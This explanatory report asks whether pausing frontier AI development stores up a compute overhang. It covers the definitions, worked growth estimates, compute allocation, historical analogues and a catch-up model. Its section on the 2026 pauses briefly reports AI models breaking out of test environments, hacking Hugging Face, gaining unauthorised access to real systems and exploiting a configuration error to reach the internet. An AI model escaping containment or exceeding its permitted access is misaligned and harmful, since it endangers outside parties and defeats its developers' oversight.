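# Slowing AI development and the compute overhang: whether a slowdown stores up faster progress, and which policies would prevent it

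## What is a compute overhang, and how could slowing AI create one?

Companies use very large quantities of specialised computing hardware to build frontier AI systems, the most capable models of their day, and the world's stock of that hardware is growing several-fold a year. Many researchers, and by 2026 many employees of AI companies, have asked governments to slow frontier development so that safety research and regulation can keep up. A common objection is that chip factories would keep producing during a slowdown, so once the restriction ended, developers could put years' worth of new chips to work at once. AI capabilities might then rise faster than they would have with no restriction. Researchers call this stored-up potential a compute overhang.

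### Compute and what developers use it for

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they deliver. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware, describes compute as essential for developing and deploying AI systems. Epoch AI counts AI chips of every type in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same performance. The chips sit in data centres that draw as much power as small cities, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company that broke ground on the first day of a two-year pause could therefore have a working data centre before the pause ended.

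Developers divide their compute between training, inference and experiments. Training builds or improves a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs get better. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Experiments test which methods work, and most are far smaller than a full training run. Research compute is all the compute developers use to make models more capable, in both training runs and experiments.

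### The definition

The most usable definition comes from AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post that this AI forecasting group published in September 2023. On this definition there is an overhang to the extent that leading AI companies could quickly raise the capabilities of their systems if they wanted to and had permission, especially by scaling up training compute. The natural unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten:

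overhang = log₁₀ (compute developers could quickly put into frontier AI ÷ compute they put into it now)

A developer who could multiply its compute by 100 has an overhang of 2, and one who could multiply it by 30 has an overhang of about 1.5. A developer already using all the compute it can get has none. Experiments also advance capabilities, so it makes sense to count all research compute in this ratio, not just the largest training run.

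Chips count toward an overhang only if frontier developers could use them quickly, so chips that a factory will deliver in three years do not count. Chips that belong to someone else count only if frontier developers could rent or buy them at short notice. Many chips do belong to someone else, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates.

### Other things that go by the same name

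People use the term loosely. In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Stein-Perlman (2023) describes asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this notion useless. As a reply under the post explains, very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware means nothing until one specifies the methods. Stein-Perlman advised people to avoid the term or define it each time.

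An older sense of the term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find. When someone finds them, there is already plenty of cheap hardware to run them, and copies of the new AI could soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term the same way. Chess is a small-scale example. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, found that the modern program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a desktop processor from 1994. This means desktop hardware was good enough for champion-level chess three years before the match, but the software to use it that well didn't exist yet.

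Bostrom's sense is mainly about inference, or how many copies of a finished system existing hardware could run. That number can be very large because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. One reader of the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and about 8 to run. devrandom (2024) estimated in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies of it at once.

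In the policy debate, a rule keeps the hardware out of frontier research, and the worry is how fast developers could build better models. The two senses are connected, because a pause that lets chips accumulate also leaves more hardware for running copies of the next model. A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, commenting under the discussion guide *Superintelligence 6*, doubted his version, finding it odd that a project would reach human-level AI without already using plenty of hardware if hardware was cheap and helpful. In the policy version, a legal cap would explain why the project hadn't used more.

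In the spring of 2023, the compute for a large training run cost about $40 million, so technology companies worth around a trillion dollars could have paid for much larger runs. AI Impacts leaves aside such cases of unspent money because a rush of new funding can speed up training even if nobody slowed down first.

Finally, algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that researchers know of, or could easily find during a slowdown, but have not yet used in frontier models. In hippke's chess comparison, modern algorithms needed about a hundredth of the compute that older ones did. A cap on large training runs might build up both hardware and algorithmic overhang, because researchers could keep refining methods in small experiments while chips accumulated. The gains would multiply, so ten times the compute, used with methods ten times as efficient, would do the work of a hundred times the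 compute.

### A worked example

Suppose governments cap frontier training at its present level for 24 months. Suppose also that frontier developers are using all the compute they can get when the cap begins, so the overhang starts at zero, and that they keep the same share of the world's chips throughout. The overhang at the end then depends only on how much the world's stock of compute has grown.

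If the stock of compute doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold during a 24-month cap, which leaves developers with an overhang of 1.2 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 16 ≈ 1.2). If the stock doubles once a year, it grows 4-fold and the overhang is 0.6 orders of magnitude. If governments also freeze the supply of chips, the stock does not grow and there is no overhang.

| Supply during a 24-month cap | Growth of the stock | Overhang added (orders of magnitude) |
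|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 16-fold | 1.2 |
| Grows 3.3-fold a year (measured since 2022) | 11-fold | 1.0 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 4-fold | 0.6 |
| Frozen | none | 0 |

The rate in the second row is a real-world estimate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, fitted a trend to the amount of AI compute that chip designers sold each quarter and found that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the same finding, gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Over two years, that range implies 7-fold to 17-fold growth, or 0.9 to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The base is already large. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips together need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly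 twice the consumption of New York City.

The assumed six-month doubling matches the growth of at least one leading company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which is a doubling every six months. But all these rates come from years in which nobody capped frontier training, and a cap might well reduce the demand for chips.

Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used in frontier language models' training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the stock of chips has grown since 2022. At these rates, training runs would have grown 25-fold (1.4 orders of magnitude) in two years without a cap, but the stock of chips would have grown only about 11-fold in that time. To return to the old trend on the day the cap ended, developers would have to use the accumulated chips and also give a single run a larger share of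 their total stock or let it run for longer.

The 24-month cap in the example is a use limit, meaning it restricts what compute may be used for. Under a use limit, the gap widens for as long as the chip supply grows faster than the permitted use. The freeze on chips is a supply limit, which restricts how much compute exists. A supply limit can slow AI without any cap on training, and it creates no new reserve because developers can still use all the hardware there is. AI Impacts similarly argues that the overhang worry clearly does not apply to policies that slow AI by raising the cost of compute or by slowing the spread of ideas.

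A use limit can also slow the growth of training compute without stopping it. Pacing means any deliberate slowing of frontier capability gains, including a pause, which stops them for a time. If a rule let training compute double each year while the stock of compute grew 3.3-fold, the gap between them would widen by a factor of 1.65 a year. After two years it would reach 0.4 orders of magnitude, less than half the gap under a complete cap.

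### The argument in four steps

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) describes the scenario people usually have in mind. A policy bans all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years, hardware keeps improving, and then the ban ends completely. Developers can immediately train systems with far more compute than before, and a burst of extremely rapid progress follows. If the supply of compute kept growing at its recent rate for all five years, which is a big assumption, the stock would be almost 400 times larger at the end, an overhang of 2.6 orders of magnitude.

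As an argument against slowing AI, the scenario has four steps:

1. **Supply keeps growing.** Chipmakers and data-centre builders carry on through the slowdown, so the compute that developers could use pulls away from the compute they do use.

2. **The limit ends suddenly, or developers evade it.** AI Impacts lists several ways in which a cap on training could disappear: it expires and the government does not renew it, a court finds it illegal, or politicians repeal it out of alarm at a foreign rival's progress. Companies might also cheat or move abroad. Under a stable cap that nobody can evade, the reserve has no effect, however large it grows.

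3. **Progress can catch up.** AI Impacts contrasts two simplified pictures. In one, there is an underlying curve of progress, and a developer who has paused jumps back onto it when the pause ends. In the other, progress merely resumes at its old rate, so that a two-year pause leaves capabilities two years behind for good. The argument needs something close to the first picture. AI Impacts puts the truth somewhere between them, and estimates of how fast a catch-up would go rest heavily on models calibrated on judgment.

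4. **The surge is worse than steady progress.** The comparison here is between two years of progress spread over two years and two years of standstill followed by the same progress all at once. Those who prefer the steady path think that time is worth most when models are close to being dangerous. Safety researchers then have the most informative systems to study, and governments and auditors can see what they are preparing for. A surge would rush through that stretch.

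The argument against slowing AI needs all four steps. The first three imply that a slowdown leads to faster progress later, but that is a reason against slowing only if the faster progress does more harm than the delay did good.

### How the idea developed

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the hardware overhang to a wide readership while discussing how quickly AI might pass from human level to far beyond it. The book focused on hardware progress itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to one of its later chapters, summarises the reasoning that more hardware progress suggests a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and therefore a faster intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems do most of the research. This leaves less opportunity to respond during the transition. The guide concludes that, on balance, more hardware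 seems bad. That conclusion favours slower growth in chips but has little bearing on whether to cap what developers train on them.

Nine years later, Altman (2023) used the same idea as a reason to move faster. *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out the strategy of OpenAI, the company he runs, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman considered whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful successors would be slow or fast. He wrote that an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination, and that an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang". If AGI comes while chips are still fairly scarce, there is less spare hardware to speed up later progress. This reasoning takes the growth of the chip supply as given.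 Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, later objected that Altman was himself trying to expand that supply, which would enlarge the overhang he had warned about.

Altman's post appeared on 24 February 2023. The following month the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The overhang then became a standard objection to pausing, and most of the careful attempts to define it date from the months that followed. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured since 2022, a six-month pause would have added only about a quarter of an order of magnitude on this scale.

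In 2026, people inside the industry called for more lasting measures. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", the stage at which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

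A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with concrete proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction reach AI above a specified level of capability. The group supports pacing but takes the overhang seriously. It expects an international agreement to gain years, possibly decades, compared with a year or so from US rules alone, but also to build up more "dry tinder", above all compute that nobody is using to advance capabilities. If the agreement then collapsed, that compute could drive a very fast takeoff, a danger that the group's own plan for an international deal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, tries to contain.

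## Where does the computing power go when frontier training slows?

If frontier training were limited, developers would still have their chips and would use them for other work. Whether they kept buying more would depend on how much that work was worth to them. The first step of the overhang argument is that the supply of compute keeps growing during a slowdown. Whether it does depends on how developers use compute now and who would still pay for it.

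### How developers divide their compute

The best recent figures come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks the compute bill down as follows, with estimates for the last two rows:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
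|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving paying customers took up at most 44% of Anthropic's computing bill in early 2025 and at most 27% a year later, even though revenue grew 14-fold. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude rose from about half of the bill to about two-thirds. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on press reports, fits this trend. It put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of roughly 60 to 40.

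The large final training runs that a cap would most likely target account for only a small part of spending on research compute. Epoch AI found this at all three companies it examined, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments. The gap is somewhat narrower when measured in calculations instead of dollars, because chips used for experiments spend more time idle while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or wait between runs. Even so, a rule that stopped only the final runs would let developers keep using most of their research compute as before.

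None of these figures separates safety research from capability research. The nearest published number is an estimate in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that using AI systems to watch the company's models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. That estimate covers operating safeguards, so it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI's safety researchers get.

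Frontier developers also use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

### How quickly chips can change jobs

A company can easily move compute from one use to another. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", spread over chips from four suppliers. In March 2026 OpenAI abruptly shut down Sora, its video generator, to free scarce computing power for other work, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*.

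Developers cannot always switch computing power to research quickly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the developers' models on their own cloud platforms, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may lack operational control over that compute and so be unable to use it for research. Security can also slow a move. When OpenAI tightened its rules in the summer of 2026, engineers had to check each type of research work separately before it could resume, and much of it had to wait for better-isolated computing environments. Some of the work took weeks to restart, even though the chips were available throughout.

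### Five places the compute can go

The simplest option is for a developer to postpone a training run and do it later with the same chips. Computing time cannot be stored, so any hours the chips sit idle are lost. But the developer still has the chips, along with any new ones that arrive in the meantime, and can use all of them for frontier training when the limit ends.

Serving customers is the most obvious use for freed chips while customers want more than developers can supply. If Anthropic had moved all of its training, research and internal compute to customers in the first half of 2026, its capacity to serve them would have roughly tripled. That is an upper bound, since its staff would still need Claude for their own work. The chips would stay available for later training, but taking them back would mean turning away paying users, so a developer might recover them gradually. Better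 efficiency would make this easier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold, so the same work needed only a little over half as much compute as a year earlier. If customer demand grew more slowly than efficiency, serving would release chips even before the limit ended.

OpenAI may have made a small shift of this kind in 2026. It dropped a five-hour usage limit for some ChatGPT subscribers for several weeks that summer, then restored it on 25 August, three days before restarting its largest paused training run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Restores 5-Hour Codex, Work Limits For ChatGPT Plus Users* (2026) reports that the company wanted to manage demand for computing. OpenAI did not link the change to the training pause, and the timing could be a coincidence.

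A slowdown can also give safety researchers more compute. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was increasing the resources it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act. The company also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments ahead of other research. Unless a rule reserves a minimum share for safety, it can move these chips back to capability research at any time. Monitoring models is a more lasting use, because it takes compute for as long as they run, but it takes too little to shrink an overhang much. Even if monitoring added 20% to the compute needed for everything a developer did, it would reduce the compute left for other purposes by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude.

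Under a cap on large runs, researchers could put more compute into experiments below the threshold, and all of that compute would be available for large runs later. Because the experiments would still advance capabilities during the cap, the slowdown would be weaker and the hardware overhang smaller than if the chips sat idle. But the extra experiments would also add to the algorithmic overhang, so the total potential for catch-up might be no smaller.

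Finally, the chips can go to another company. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer and now part of SpaceX, could not use its Colossus 1 data centre and handed it over to Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. A developer that slowed down alone could likewise rent out its chips. If the tenant were a rival still training frontier models, the compute would stay in frontier research and the industry would hardly slow. If the tenant were a business running finished models, the chips would return to frontier training only when the lease ended or a developer bought the tenant out. Compute can also move between countries if only one of them imposes a limit.

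Wherever the chips go, almost all of them remain usable for frontier training later. The size of the reserve therefore depends mainly on how many new chips arrive.

### Would a pause cut chip purchases?

In 2026 buyers wanted far more AI hardware than manufacturers could deliver. Second Thoughts reports that the AI boom began with plenty of spare manufacturing capacity. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mainly for video games, and could easily redirect that capacity to AI. By the spring of 2026 there was none to spare. Anthropic began limiting access to its tools at busy times in March, and its service was down for about 30 minutes a day in April. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code, stopped accepting new subscribers for its programming assistant. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip launched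 in 2022, rose by around 30% between November and late April because customers who could not get newer chips turned to older ones. These conditions support the earlier example's assumption that developers would enter a slowdown with no spare compute.

The same Hindustan Times article compares planned investment by hardware buyers and makers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had tripled their combined capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion for 2026. About 50 of the largest manufacturers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment had raised theirs by only half, and would invest less than a third as much as the five buyers. TSMC, which makes most of the world's cutting-edge processors, planned to spend about $55 billion in 2026, and analysts expected it to spend $65 billion in 2027.

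More money cannot quickly remove the physical limits on computing power. TSMC's most advanced factories were already running at full capacity, and a new one takes two to three years to build. The three big producers of the fast memory that AI chips need had sold most of their 2026 output, and demand looked likely to exceed supply for at least another three years. Data centres also need power, and in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users of electricity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

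These bottlenecks limit how fast an overhang can build up, but they also mean that a fall in orders might not reduce chip output for some time. If frontier developers bought fewer chips, manufacturers could sell the spare chips to the next customers in the queue, and rental prices would drop before factories cut production. Existing contracts could also delay a fall in output. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the capacity. The figure came from an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus. Anthropic also says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

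New orders are harder to predict. One view is that demand would stay high even if models stopped improving. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most businesses do not use the most advanced models and would continue to adopt AI without new ones. Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast about slowing AI, argues that people have barely begun to use existing models. Anthropic's accounts partly support this view. In the first half of 2026 the company earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on all its compute, and it said customers wanted more than it could supply.

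The other view is that weaker progress at the frontier would reduce investment. Anthropic has bought compute for a much larger business than it has now. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than double its annual revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026. To cover that, customers would have to spend far more, and many investors expect better models to persuade them to. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes the core business plan as having AI systems build their successors, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A pause would block that plan. PYMNTS cites data showing that the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from corporate customers. Even if Mikhailov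 is right about the typical business, spending could fall if the largest customers are the ones paying for each new advance.

No one has measured how much of the demand for chips depends on continued frontier progress. But so many chips are already on order that a collapse in investment would come too late to prevent most of the build-up during a two-year cap. If the stock of computing power grew 3.3-fold in the first year but only twofold in the second, as new orders dried up, the overhang would still reach 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.0 in the earlier example. Even if the stock stopped growing after the first year, the overhang would be 0.5 orders of magnitude. Over five years, a collapse in investment could reduce the overhang much more, because hardware makers already fear being stuck with idle factories, and a decision not to build one reduces supply two or three years later.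 It is therefore fairly safe to assume that supply keeps growing for the first year or so of a pause, but steadily less safe after that.

### The pauses of 2026

The closest real cases began in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued in the meantime.

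Anthropic's halt was also partial. The company paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after discovering that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

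OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause was broader, suspending both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and its staff's use of them. It lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some of the freed compute presumably went into security work, because during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments.

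Neither company disclosed how many chips stood idle or what share moved to other uses. OpenAI said only that its security work had come at "great cost" and had delayed frontier research. The only outside estimate comes from experts quoted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), who put the compute cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the training OpenAI postponed, and even the higher figure is about 0.03% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI had committed to spending on compute that year. Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers and some training researchers to security and related work during an earlier security drive that began in April, but it gave no corresponding figures for compute.

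The pauses have not visibly interrupted the supply of hardware. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, had doubled between the second and third quarters to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated the same month, said Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. An interruption would have been surprising, because buyers order capacity a year or more ahead and had mostly committed themselves long before July.

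The pauses were also too short to store up much compute. At the measured growth rate, the world's stock grows by about 5% (0.02 orders of magnitude) in two weeks. Because both companies said they were fixing specific security problems, investors and suppliers could expect training to resume soon.

Competition helps explain why the pauses were so brief. As Rodriguez argues, every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down substantially unless the whole industry does. A pause of several years would have to bind all the leading developers at once, so none of them could justify buying more chips to keep up with a rival that was still training. Unlike any company in 2026, TSMC would then have to decide whether to build factories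 that would open two or three years later, without knowing whether frontier training would have resumed by then.

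## Could AI development catch up after a pause, and how fast?

When a pause ends, developers will probably have several times as much compute as when it began. How quickly they could use it to build better AI systems depends on what limited their progress before the pause. If they mostly lacked chips, they could recover much of the lost time by using the chips that accumulated during the pause, but not if they mostly lacked ideas, experience or the results of the last experiment.

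### Two pictures of resumption

AI Impacts contrasts two pictures of progress after a pause. If progress resumes at its old rate after a pause from January 2027 to January 2029, a system that would have appeared in January 2028 appears in January 2030, and every later system is also two years late. If developers instead jump back to the underlying curve, by early 2029 they have the systems they would have had without the pause.

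AI Impacts suggests a thought experiment to test whether AI progress depends on compute alone or also on better methods. How good would a model have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4? If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute alone sets the pace, and developers could catch up quickly after a pause. If it would have been much weaker, better methods account for much of GPT-4's performance, and developers can catch up only if methods also improve during the pause.

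Better methods seem to matter about as much as more chips. Estimates for language models suggest that new methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 a year, which would be a 12-fold gain over a two-year pause. The stock of chips would grow about 11-fold in that time at its recent rate. If the pause stopped all research on methods, the accumulated chips could therefore make up only about half of the lost progress straight away.

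Even that half would take time. A large training run takes weeks or months, however many chips a developer owns. Researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next, and extra chips let them run more experiments at once but don't shorten that sequence. If a fifth of research time goes into steps that extra chips cannot speed up, ten times as many chips would make research at most 3.6 times as fast, and no number of chips could make it more than five times as fast. Restarting also takes time, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

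Developers also learn from building each generation of models. AI Impacts gives the example of a training run of 10²⁸ calculations, which would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. Problems that appear only in very large runs are hard to study in small ones, so a developer that skipped a generation might waste part of its new compute on mistakes it would otherwise have made in a smaller run.

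AI progress also helps produce further progress, and a pause could interrupt this. Better models help researchers write code and run experiments. They also bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and produce data on how people use them. AI Impacts concludes that these feedback loops make a full return to the old curve even less realistic. How much the loops matter depends on the kind of pause. If a rule stopped only frontier training, developers could still sell access to their existing models, collect data from users, and use the models to assist their researchers. They would mainly lose the extra help and revenue that newer models would have brought.

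### Evidence from other technologies

AI Impacts doubted that history offers a close parallel, meaning a technology that an outside event held back while its main input kept improving. In 2023, Heninger searched for one in 21 case studies of sudden technological progress and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly track the cost and output of technologies over time. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs for a clear upward trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. This pattern counted as overhang only if an outside event, such as a war or a law, caused the pause and better inputs drove the recovery.

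No case met the whole description. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to military work. Apart from a new record in 1947, it made no significant progress until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime, and jet engines developed for military aircraft became widely available to private buyers after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very rapid progress followed. But the record never quite returned to its pre-war trend, and progress then paused again.

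Optical cables fit the graph better, but the cause of their stall was technical. Their capacity stalled and then caught up because one generation of cable needed three separate design changes before it would work, whereas most earlier generations had needed one. Prohibition is closer to a deliberate pause, since it banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign of a sudden fall in costs.

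A reader replied with another candidate. The Washington Naval Treaty and its successors limited the major navies' warships from 1922 to 1936, while aircraft designs and engines kept improving. The United States then built aircraft carriers rapidly during the Second World War. By the reader's count, its carrier fleet grew about eightfold between 1941 and 1945, if a small escort carrier counts as 30% of a full-sized one.

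Heninger found figures that seemed to show an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the navies of the other great powers. After consulting a writer on naval history, Heninger decided the figures were too unreliable to use, because they mixed warships with support vessels and were wrong by a factor of ten in places. World War II is a bigger problem for the comparison, because the United States would have built many carriers after 1941 even without a treaty. Still, a government might well lift an AI pause because of a conflict or a rival's progress, and developers would then spend heavily just as they gained access to the stored compute.

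Heninger gives several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the suspension a year later. A ban also dampens enthusiasm, so investors and skilled people leave the field, and the skilled people are slow to return. Keeping some restrictions makes a sudden end to a pause less likely, but it doesn't affect how fast developers could catch up if one did end suddenly. The loss of skilled people would slow the catch-up, because returning developers would have chips without enough experienced staff to use them.

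Another reader of the post on AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by the difficulty of research into the technology itself. AI may instead be held back by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier development. The land speed record gives this objection some support. It is the only case in which Heninger found faster growth after an outside interruption, and its key input came from another industry, which never stopped improving that input.

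The search is therefore evidence that technologies don't normally catch up fully after a pause. It is weaker evidence against a partial catch-up, because very few of the graphs show a real test, where an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving.

### A model of catching up

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by a single economist at Texas A&M University, gives the most explicit calculation for AI. It covers the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that this period would last 18 months at full speed. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), uses the same model and lists both the growth of compute and its effect on research speed as assumptions. The calibration is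 illustrative, so the results show what follows from these judgments and assumptions.

Two equations describe the developer:

K(t) = K₀ · e^(Gt)

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the time in months since the takeoff period began.
- K is the developer's total compute, K₀ is the amount it starts with, and G is the monthly growth rate. Compute doubles every six months, which makes G about 0.116.
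- F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. dF/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- x is the share of compute that goes to capability research. It is one half at full speed and zero during a pause.
- φ(F) is the productivity of research when the best model has capability F. Better models speed up research, so φ rises tenfold between the start and the end.
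- ε is the strength of the link between research compute and research speed. If ε were 1, ten times the compute would make research ten times as fast. Gan sets it at 1/2, so ten times the compute gives √10, or about 3.2 times the speed.

Gan calls the term (xK)^ε research capacity. If the developer keeps x constant, research capacity grows at the rate γ = εG. Compute doubles every six months, so with ε = 1/2, research capacity doubles every 12 months.

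The catch-up formula takes only a few lines to derive. Dividing the second equation by φ(F) leaves everything about capability on one side and research capacity on the other. It follows that reaching any given capability takes a fixed total of research capacity, added up month by month, whenever the developer does the work. Without a pause, the total by month t₀ is proportional to

e^(γt₀) − 1

If the developer pauses at month z for δ months, it loses the research capacity it would have used in that time, which is proportional to

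e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz)

It has to make up this loss before it reaches the same capability. Setting the two totals equal gives the new date, t_p:

e^(γt_p) = e^(γt₀) + e^(γz) · (e^(γδ) − 1)

The function φ drops out, so once the length of the takeoff period is fixed, the new date does not depend on how strongly better models speed up research. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the paper's algebra, but readers can check this part by hand.

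Because research capacity doubles every 12 months, e^(γt) equals 2^(t/12). For a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff period, the right-hand side is 2^(18/12) + (2^(12/12) − 1), or 2.83 + 1 = 3.83. The takeoff period then ends at month 12 × log₂ 3.83, or about 23.2, so the 12-month pause delays its end by only about 5.2 months. Gan gives the same 5.2-month figure, and the other results below are calculated with the same formula.

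The developer resumes at month 12 with four times its original compute and twice its original research capacity. It covers in 11.2 months what would have taken 18. The delay shrinks from 12 months for the first new capabilities to about six months for those at the halfway point of the scale and 5.2 months for the last.

A later pause leaves more of the delay in place. If the developer stops at month 12 instead, the takeoff period ends at about month 27.3, and 9.3 months of the delay remain. Its research capacity has doubled by month 12, so it loses twice as much research during a year's pause. It also has only the last third of the takeoff period left to catch up.

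The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. Every row uses Gan's values except where it states a change.

| Case | End without a pause | End with the pause | Delay that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start | month 18 | month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 12-month pause from month 12 | month 18 | month 27.3 | 9.3 months |
| 24-month pause at the start | month 18 | month 30.5 | 12.5 months |
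| 12-month pause at the start, 9-month takeoff period | month 9 | month 17.1 | 8.1 months |
| 12-month pause at the start, 36-month takeoff period | month 36 | month 38.0 | 2.0 months |

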